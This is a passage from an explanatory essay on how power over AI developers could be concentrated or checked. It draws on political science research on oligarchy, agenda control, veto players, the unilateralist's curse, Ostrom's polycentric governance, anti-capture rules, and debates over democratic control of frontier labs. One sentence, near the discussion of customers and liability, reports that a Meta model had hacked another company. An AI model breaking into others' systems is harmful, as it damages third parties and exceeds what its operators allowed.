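A few people can also run a large body by deciding what it discusses. Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had missed this kind of power in New Haven. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), they argued that a person or group has power when it can confine public debate to questions that don't threaten it. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that he will look disloyal, or that nobody will support him. Dahl's method would record no conflict and therefore no exercise of power. Bachrach and Baratz added that New Haven's leading families cared little about two of the three subjects Dahl had chosen, party nominations and the public schools, so their absence from those decisions showed very little about their power.

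Even when everything does come to a vote, the person who arranges the votes may be able to choose the result. Imagine a council of 99 that must decide whether a company should release a model now, delay it or cancel it. The members fall into three equal groups:

- 33 prefer release to delay, and delay to cancellation
- 33 prefer delay to cancellation, and cancellation to release
- 33 prefer cancellation to release, and release to delay

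Release beats delay, delay beats cancellation, and cancellation beats release, each by 66 votes to 33. If members vote for what they prefer, the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. A chair who wants the model released puts delay against cancellation first, then puts the winner, delay, against release. A chair who wants it cancelled starts with release against delay. This works equally well with three members or 3,000, if their preferences are split in the same proportions.

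The power to keep issues off the agenda is hard to study. Most conceivable issues never reach any agenda, usually because nobody cares about them, and a researcher needs a way to tell these from the issues that somebody blocked.

### Oligarchy in online communities

Michels argued that large groups delegate because it is hard to get thousands of people into one place. Online communities don't have that difficulty, so they are a good test of whether his conclusion depends on it. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) studied 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host of sites that volunteers write and edit together. Using the record of every edit from the company's founding in 2004 until April 2010, they tracked what happened to each wiki's administrators, the members with formal authority, as the wiki grew.

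All three of Shaw and Hill's predictions held. The odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator were 19% lower for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors (a 2.7-fold increase, if they used natural logarithms). A 1% rise in the number of accounts went with a 3% rise in the administrators' own administrative edits, after adjusting for total administrative activity. It also went with a 5% rise in the number of edits by experienced contributors that administrators undid. Shaw and Hill concluded that a small group, present from the beginning, had tended to monopolise formal authority and used it to restrict other experienced members.

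That is good evidence that open membership doesn't keep authority open, but weaker evidence of oligarchy in Michels's full sense, in which leaders put their own interests before the members'. An administrator who undoes an experienced editor's work may be protecting her position or fixing a mistake on a page that now has many more readers. Wiki administrators also don't generally face regular elections against an organised opposition, so the study can't show whether such elections would have made a difference. Shaw and Hill noticed that some wikis looked much more democratic than others and left the reasons to future research.

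### Whose preferences American policy follows

The best-known evidence on whether a few people can rule a whole country comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. The table shows how strongly each set of preferences was linked to policy.

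| Whose preferences | Each tested alone | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Several journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

The two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to estimate each group's separate influence on policy. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) simulated data with these properties and gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. In over 20% of his trials, the method still estimated the citizens' effect as practically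 zero. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. Policy changed 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle earners wanted a change, compared with 52% when the same share of the affluent did.

In a separate objection, Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the two groups' preferences diverge, policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent are twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favour. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this claim rests on 5.1% of the data, and that giving middle earners the same success rate there would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. He didn't assess how much those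 20 outcomes mattered. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too also have no protection when the two groups disagree, which is the case that matters for capture.

Gilens had also tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows how this can mislead. Suppose that among policies the rich like more than the poor do, the chance of adoption rises from 35% to 45% as support among the poor rises from 20% to 40%. Among policies the poor like more, it rises from 30% to 40% as their support rises from 60% to 80%. In both sets, adoption is more likely when more of the poor support a policy, yet a single line fitted to all four points is flat. When Enns simulated a country in which rich and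 poor had equal influence, Gilens's method estimated an effect of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as Gilens's actual results of 0.02 and 0.46.

Enns doesn't claim that the poor and the middle class have equal influence. In further simulations, only one group had any influence, but a corrected method wrongly found that both did. So these data can't show whether American policy ignores the average citizen. They are even weaker evidence about rule by a few, because a family at the 90th percentile in 2022 had an income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

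The comparison between the public as a whole and organised business is more useful, since their preferences are easier to tell apart. Enns found effects of 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The public clearly has some influence on these figures. But business groups have an influence not far from that of the whole public while representing far fewer people, as Olson would have expected.

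### Votes in token-governed organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, manages software and money on a blockchain, and holders of its tokens vote on changes. DAOs publish every vote and the rules for counting it, and most let anyone buy tokens. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

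Votes in these organisations are usually allotted by token rather than one per person, so much of this concentration reflects unequal wealth. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measures inequality in five such organisations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one holder has nearly everything. The coefficient for voting power was above 0.94 in all five, but for token ownership it was already above 0.99 in four of them. The literature review in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) lists five earlier studies that also found voting power highly concentrated. These findings don't show what would happen in a council where each member has one vote.

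Pahari and colleagues' findings about the voting rules are more relevant. Of the 48 organisations, 36 made holders register before voting, and on average only 21% of the tokens they held were registered. Many of the rest were held through exchanges or lending services that could not register them or came under pressure not to.

Another rule, meant to stop outsiders from buying control, has concentrated votes in the hands of intermediaries. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in ten of which the attacker bought enough tokens on the open market to win a vote and take the treasury. Some DAOs therefore let people vote only with tokens they have locked up, sometimes for as long as four years, and none of those in the sample had suffered this kind of attack. But many holders don't want to lock up their money, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them,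 passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of the voting power in the DAO Curve, so anyone who controls Convex controls Curve. Another, Aura, has 65% in Balancer.

Delegation often concentrated votes further, as Michels would have predicted. In a fifth of the organisations, the ten most powerful delegates together held over five percentage points more of the vote than the ten largest direct voters. The exception was 0x, the only organisation that let holders split their votes among several delegates.

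### The typographers' union

The best counterexample to Michels is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organised parties had competed for its leadership for decades. They ran full slates of candidates, criticised each other's records and regularly turned each other out of office. In Dahl's terms, the union had both contestation and inclusiveness, a combination very few unions had.

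Lipset, Trow and Coleman attributed the union's democracy only partly to its written constitution, under which members elected their national officers directly. Printers often worked at night, so they spent much of their free time with other printers, in clubs, sports teams and benefit societies that the union's leaders didn't run. There they talked about union politics and learned to organise and make speeches, so political skill wasn't confined to the officials. The local unions were older than the national one and had kept much of their independence, so a party that lost nationally could keep a local base. Rules on hiring and dismissal also made it hard to punish a printer for opposing the leadership.

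Printers were well paid and respected, so a president who lost office could return to the trade without losing much income or standing. The officials Michels described, by contrast, had often escaped manual work through their posts and had a strong reason to keep them.

The printers' case refutes the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but Lipset, Trow and Coleman were nearly as pessimistic as Michels about most other organisations, because they thought this combination of conditions was rare. A council over an AI developer could copy some of these conditions, for example by guaranteeing members their old jobs back and giving a defeated faction its own staff and budget. It would be much harder to copy the printers' shared trade, similar pay and common social world, which helped the losing side trust the winners with power until the next election. A council of investors, officials, researchers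 and members of the public would lack those ties.

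## The case that rules and separate powers matter more than numbers

The printers' union owed its democracy to things like strong local unions and rules on hiring, not to its size. A third position in this debate, generalised from such cases, is that a narrow group's chance of taking over a governing body depends on whose consent a decision needs, who chooses the members, and who can see what they do. On this view, the number of members matters little by itself.

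Research on countries gives this position some support. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, sorted power-sharing institutions into three types. Inclusive institutions, such as ethnic quotas, bring more groups into government. Dispersive institutions, such as federalism, divide power among regions, and constraining institutions, such as independent courts, limit what any leader may do. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, then examined which democracies survived between 1975 and 2015. They found that only constraining institutions consistently helped democracies survive. Inclusive ones helped only in countries recovering from conflict, and dispersive ones did harm there. Part of the link may run the other way, since keeping courts independent is easier in a secure democracy.

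### Veto players

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) builds a general theory around veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are the three veto players for ordinary laws.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses a diagram to explain the effect of adding veto players. Each point on the diagram is a possible policy, and one of them is the current policy. Each veto player has a circle centered on the policy she likes best and passing through the current one. She will accept a move to any point inside her circle because it is closer to what she wants. Policy can change only to a point where all the circles overlap. Adding a veto player may shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

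The same thing happens when the options lie along a line. Suppose a company currently tests each model for six months before release, and everyone prefers the testing period closest to her own favourite.

| Veto player added | Favourite period | Would accept | Changes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 2 months | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 6 months |
| Safety council | 5 months | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months |
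| Investors | 3 months | 0 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Regulator | 8 months | 6 to 10 months | None |

The investors' veto makes no difference because their preferred option lies between the board's and the council's. Tsebelis calls this absorption and warns that simply counting veto players can mislead. A company could give vetoes to ten investors who want much the same thing and be hardly more constrained than if it gave a veto to one.

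A council that decides by majority counts as a single veto player, however many members it has. Tsebelis shows that as such a council grows, the changes it will accept generally come closer to those that one person at the centre of its members' views would accept. So a council of 500 may restrain a company about as much as that one person would. Dividing the 500 into two chambers that must both agree could restrain the company more, provided the chambers differ. Tsebelis quotes Madison's remark in *Federalist No. 62* that "sinister combinations" become less likely the more dissimilar the two bodies are.

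The European Union changed its voting rule without changing which governments voted. Before the Single European Act took effect in 1987, the governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The act introduced qualified majority voting, which turned them into one collective veto player. They passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

Who makes the proposal also matters. If only the board and the safety council have vetoes and the board can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a little over four months. If the council makes the offer, it will propose five.

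Tsebelis excludes cases in which a veto player accepts a worse policy in return for some other benefit, because such deals would make almost any outcome possible. This omission matters a great deal for capture. A company's critics can use his theory to work out how many people must agree to a change, but not how hard it would be to win their agreement with such a deal.

### What a veto protects

A veto protects the status quo, which is whatever happens when the parties don't agree. Tsebelis takes no side on whether that is good, since it depends on whether one likes the status quo. He argues, for example, that having many veto players keeps budget deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

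For an AI developer, the rule about what happens by default can matter more than who sits on the oversight bodies. Suppose two bodies oversee training runs, and each independently favours a given run half the time. If the company needs permission from both, the run goes ahead 25% of the time. If the company may proceed unless both order it to stop, the run goes ahead 75% of the time. The members and their opinions are the same in both cases, but one body can block the run alone only when the company needs permission.

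Vetoes over new restrictions help a company that likes the existing rules. Suppose there are five veto players, and the company has an independent 10% chance of controlling each one. To get a rule changed in its favour, it needs all five, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. To block a new safety rule, it needs only one, and the chance of controlling at least one is 41%.

People who can only refuse may also lose influence over everything else. Tsebelis cites Livy's account of the Roman tribunes, who could veto official acts on behalf of the common people. Livy wrote that the tribunes had become objects of contempt because they could only protest while the other party held executive power. Tsebelis also expects judges and bureaucrats to act more independently when the legislature is deadlocked. Managers would probably do the same in a company with a deadlocked council.

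Strong vetoes may not last, either. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as powerful upper houses, when the same political forces do not consistently control both those institutions and the rest of the legislature. An upper house is therefore more likely to survive if it nearly always agrees with the lower house, and such an upper house does little to restrain the lower one.

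### The power to refuse and the power to act

A harmful step becomes less likely when more people can veto it, but more likely when more people can take it on their own. If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of taking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For *N* independent actors who each have probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This can happen without bad motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine actors who all want what is best for everyone but make random errors in judging whether a step would do good. If each can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group. In one version of their model, a single actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and with four actors the chance that at least one does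 so is about 50%. Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, which many other people could also have done.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority vote follows the middle of the group's estimates, which becomes more reliable as the group grows, whereas unilateral action follows the highest estimate, which becomes less reliable.

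The curse also applies to refusal. A single overcautious veto player can block a good step, and each added veto player makes this more likely. The table gives the results for ten actors who each independently misjudge a step 10% of the time.

| Rule | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 65% | Almost never |
| Six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 65% |

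The majority rule performs this well only if the errors are independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. If all ten make the same mistakes, every figure in the table becomes 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share what they know, discount their own enthusiasm, or hold a vote and abide by it. They concede that history doesn't clearly favour this advice, because people who defied their contemporaries started much of what now counts as progress. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little more unilateral action helped.

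The distinction complicates any plan to disperse power over AI by breaking up the largest developers. If one giant were split into ten companies, each would have less power over everyone else, but ten boards, rather than one, could each decide to release a dangerous model.

### Ostrom's polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what it takes for many centres of power to govern well together. In a polycentric system, several partly independent bodies each have their own powers and monitor one another. Much of her evidence came from fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such resources unless the state or a private owner took them over.

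Ostrom found communities that had managed for centuries without either. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of the fine, which gave him a personal reason to enforce the rule.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight conditions that the long-lasting systems tended to share:

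- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
- a chance for most of the people under the rules to help change them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets the users make their own rules
- in larger systems, several layers of organisation, with small units inside bigger ones

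Only the last of these, which is to keep small units, directly concerns size. The communities in her main cases had 50 to 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource and lived with the results of their own decisions.

AI developers meet few of these conditions. It is hard to say who the users of a general-purpose model are, because almost anyone may be affected by it. Outsiders can't see a training run the way a villager can count her neighbour's cows. Small penalties for a first offence make sense only if everyone can survive that offence. *The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), nevertheless proposes a polycentric system for AI, with checks and balances among the people, the state, companies and the most capable AI systems, which it treats as a fourth actor in society. The proposal is mainly conceptual, and it assumes a liberal democracy that can already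 distribute power.

### Rules against capture

Many organisations protect themselves with simpler rules. Each rule works mainly against one or two of the three routes to capture: payment, filling the seats, and dependence.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Filling the seats | Members start with little expertise |
| Rotation | Lasting deals and dependence | Members leave once they know the job |
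| Staggered terms | Filling the seats quickly | A bad majority takes years to replace |
| Secret ballots | Payment for a particular vote | The public can't judge individual members |
| Outside enforcement | Dependence on the organisation under scrutiny | Money, and a second body to protect |

Selection by lot is the one case where larger numbers clearly help. If 30% of the people in the pool favour a company, a random panel of nine has a 10% chance of containing a majority who do, while a panel of 101 has a chance below one in 50,000. But a lottery is fair only if the list it draws from is fair, and the members of a citizens' assembly on AI would still depend on the staff who brief them.

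Rotation makes it less worthwhile for a company to spend years cultivating a member, but it too leaves members dependent on the staff.

Staggered terms slow down anyone trying to change a board, including reformers. On a board of nine where one seat falls vacant each year, whoever controls appointments needs five years to choose a majority. If a company has already captured the board, honest appointers also need five years to win it back.

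Secret ballots discourage bribery because the buyer can't check how a member voted, although he can still promise to pay every member if the result goes his way. Secret ballots don't help when a member sincerely believes a misleading briefing.

Outside enforcement has the best evidence behind it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing spending as the gap between a project's official cost and what independent engineers estimated it should have cost. Raising the share of projects audited by the government from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. It helped only where villagers could not easily leave the work to others and local elites could not easily take over.

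That experiment came close to directly comparing wider participation with an outside check, and the outside check worked better. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that wider participation had a large effect in villages without an audit, which disappeared in villages with one. They suggest that people monitor a project less when they expect a competent official to do it. Wider participation may therefore do more good than Olken's average result suggests in places with no credible outside auditor.

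### *Who Can Say No?*

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) applies this way of thinking to AI developers. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use this ability when they should have. An evaluator who may only inspect a model and publish a warning has no control in this sense.

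They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What happens if AI systems come to build new ones more quickly than people can check them?

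Each answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested that power, the organisation should admit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untried power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and cite Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

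For the second question, they propose a supervisor inside each company with an employee's access, money from a pooled fund and the power to stop certain actions. These actions include starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators provides the access, but they argue that it lacks independent funding and the power to stop anything.

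For the third question, a company would publish how long it took to build each generation of its systems and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also commit in advance to the checks it must finish before the next major step. This commitment would change the default more than a power to stop does, because an unfinished check would hold the company back without anyone having to intervene. At first it would be only a public promise, which the company could break. It would become binding only once a contract enforced it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think such contracts should take effect only when enough companies have signed.

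Their demand that decision-makers be named conflicts with the case for secret ballots. A named decision-maker is easier to hold to account, but also easier to reward or threaten. Their compromise is to tell the public who was responsible for a decision and whether anyone challenged it, but to tell only the supervisor who the challengers were.

The paper is weak evidence. It lists fifty older mechanisms, such as the football referee and the flight recorder, but Rosenbacke and colleagues chose them to illustrate their principles and say the examples are not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. The list includes some failures, such as Enron's auditor, but the paper doesn't compare places that had a mechanism with places that didn't, as Olken did. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

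Rosenbacke and colleagues' most useful precedent is the New York clearing house, through which banks supervised one another by agreement before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the others to settle its payments. An AI developer that left a supervision contract would lose nothing comparable unless its investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refused to deal with an unsupervised company, as Rosenbacke and colleagues urge.

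## The case against putting AI developers under democratic bodies

Some people who fear concentrated power over AI don't want assemblies, councils or governments to control the companies that build it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise, but warns against any policy that would slow American model releases. Other opponents of democratic control have little in common with him. One wants government agencies to control the companies, while others distrust governments as much as companies. These critics don't share a single alternative, so each objection has to be judged separately.

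### Himmelreich's argument

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes the call to democratise AI to mean that more people should be more involved in more decisions, from a system's design to its deployment. He rejects that call on five grounds.

Himmelreich first argues that no real demand for legitimacy calls for this kind of participation. His argument is harder to accept for a company whose decisions bind many outsiders who can't overrule them than for a hospital's scheduling software, which nobody expects the public to vote on. He published his paper in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

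He also thinks that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and take so many resources that it would lead to injustices of its own. The burden does grow quickly. If 100 people spend eight days on each decision, 50 decisions a year would take 40,000 days of work, about a year's work for 180 full-time employees. People with steady hours and no small children would find it easiest to attend.

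His fourth objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted, because the public would overlook some problems and create others. Finally, he considers participation the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. For example, if a welfare agency's software wrongly stops a woman's benefits, she needs her money back and a working appeal more than a seat on a design panel.

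These objections are compatible with regulating the companies. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For a frontier developer, that might mean a licensing agency that gives public reasons for its decisions and whose head the legislature can dismiss. *Power to the People?* (2022) is more sympathetic to participation but also limits it, leaving matters of significant public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law, to democratic institutions and legislation.

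The weak point in this case is the assumption that existing institutions will regulate AI developers. As of November 2025, Congress had not passed any law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies are filling a vacuum left by Congress, most recently with a voluntary White House accord under which they regulate themselves. Himmelreich could answer that Congress and the agencies should be repaired. A country that can't pass an AI law is also unlikely to give a citizens' assembly binding power.

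A better reply is that most of his objections apply to one version of the demand, in which the public takes part in everything. A single panel of 100 people who spent eight days a year deciding how much risk to accept would cost about $240,000 a year at $300 each per day. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, similarly proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, with experts working within those limits. It also suggests comparing the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful deployment. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though it grants that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

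### Competence and speed

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei how Anthropic should choose the principles in Claude's constitution. Patel was troubled that people at Anthropic write the constitution and can change it at any time, even though much economic activity may come to depend on systems that follow it.

Amodei described three "loops" for shaping AI constitutions. In the first, Anthropic revises its constitution when it is unhappy with a model. In the second, different companies publish their own constitutions, which outsiders can compare. In the third, the wider society contributes, for instance through the poll that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. He also raised the "crazy idea" that representative governments might have input, but said, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." In principle, a law could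 require every model's constitution to open with the same section, which would override the rest. He thought that was too rigid, but wondered whether a much lighter version might work.

So Amodei was objecting to legislators drafting the rules, at least for now. He doesn't object to every public veto, and in June 2026 he proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe technology "in a narrow way", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026). A slow agency with that power would delay a release only if the company needed its permission first.

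Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that the speed of concentrated power also makes "dumb decisions" more likely, and that decision-makers should at least have to give reasons. They wrote just after four directors on OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and gave only a vague explanation. He returned within days.

Amodei told Patel he worried that somebody would one day walk into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between A and B. He would say he had to eat lunch, pick B, and only later learn that this was the most consequential decision of all.

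Many important decisions aren't very urgent. A company needs to respond within hours if its model breaks into someone's computers, but it can take months to decide on a model's principles. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, which is long enough for a citizens' panel to meet. Zuckerberg nevertheless thinks a policy that delayed American releases by even a month could put American leadership at significant risk, because leads in AI can be as short as a few weeks. Meta's delay doesn't contradict his view, since its American rivals were free to carry on, but he would need to show that a month matters so much.

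One form of the argument from competence concerns government officials. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems. More money would partly fix this, and the insiders have a stake in whether the center is seen as capable.

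The other form of the argument is that most ordinary people can't judge a safety test. But engineers are no better placed than the public to answer some questions. An essay from Publix, a German journalism centre, lists some of them: who funds the research, who owns the data, and who decides what counts as progress. The public could settle these and leave the technical work to experts, as *The urban right to AI* proposes.

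The division isn't perfectly clean, though. Suppose a panel will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The release goes ahead if the company's engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 20,000, but not if they estimate it at 1 in 5,000. Whoever makes the estimate therefore decides whether the release goes ahead, so the panel needs a source of estimates that the company doesn't control.

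### Customers, competitors and courts

Zuckerberg's alternative to democratic control is to spread the technology. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that people and institutions with competing interests naturally check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg thinks, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business.

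In September 2026 Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his view that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also expects users to abandon AI agents that don't follow their instructions. As an example, he cited Meta's decision to delay Muse without asking its rivals to do the same.

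A November 2026 opinion piece on the conservative site Townhall turns this into an argument about democracy. It starts from a *60 Minutes* interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei said no one had. The columnist thinks no one should have, because voters can give a decision legitimacy but not competence, and their fears would stop most new technology. The columnist calls the free market "a different form of democracy" that punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones.

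Customers, however, are a much narrower group than the public. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, according to CBS News, and fewer than 3% of American households have paid subscriptions to AI tools, according to a figure cited by the Cato Institute (2026). Many more people use the free versions and could stop using them. But a firm that buys a model to replace its call centre staff has far more influence on the developer than the workers who are replaced.

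A model can also harm people who never bought it. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Liability is supposed to deal with such cases, but it works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the profit. But a company worth $300 billion can't lose more than $300 billion, so its own expected loss is only $3 billion, which is less than the profit.

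Another problem with Zuckerberg's example of the lawyers is that they would argue before a judge neither side had chosen, under rules neither side could rewrite. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues more generally that people have to design checks and balances, and that competition without them can lead to collusion and arms races as well as to equilibrium. Access to legal help would also be unequal. Meta plans to give away a basic service and auction extra computing power, so a landlord could still afford more help than his tenant.

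Some dangerous uses of AI have no opposing party to check them. If one user in a million would misuse a tool for designing pathogens, a billion users would include about 1,000 such people. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, but he is less confident about biological weapons, where he says there are few precedents for judging the risk. He also doesn't rely on the market alone. He wants developers to give the government early versions of new models, and Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

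The Townhall columnist also concedes that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches". Someone who believes that AI developers hold power over the public could agree and conclude that democratic bodies should oversee them. The two sides disagree about whether a frontier developer is more like a carmaker, whose customers can go elsewhere, or more like a government.

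### Control by one government

A democratic body usually relies on a government to enforce its orders, so public control of a developer could become control by whoever runs the executive branch. In the September 2026 CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments.

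In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Hours later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said Anthropic had accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted, but refused domestic mass surveillance and weapons that fire without any human involvement. He said the government could buy data that private firms had collected and analyse it in bulk with AI. The law didn't forbid this, he said, because nobody had found it useful before AI. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle.

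Governments can also push developers to go faster. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson then revealed that his agency was investigating several of the companies, and days later Trump appointed him to a federal task force that manages relations with them.

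These episodes are a good reason not to put a developer under a single ministry. They are weaker evidence against democratic bodies in general, because Austin objects that the administration acted against the companies without any involvement from a legislature or a public vote. Landemore's assembly, for instance, would be independent of both governments and companies. Private ownership didn't protect Anthropic from Hegseth either. Anthropic's refusal was only a company policy, so its leaders could reverse it, and it didn't bind competitors. A law against bulk surveillance would bind every developer and agency, but a legislature would have to pass it and the executive would have to obey it.

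Timing is another problem for Amodei's preferred solution. A writer for the newsletter Obsolete points out that Amodei expects joint oversight to take years, yet has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If so, the companies would keep control during the period that worries him. The same writer asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to giving governments a say in their use. The comparison is apt if Amodei's forecast is right, but much less so if AI develops slowly enough for legislatures to catch up.

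### Founders committed to a mission

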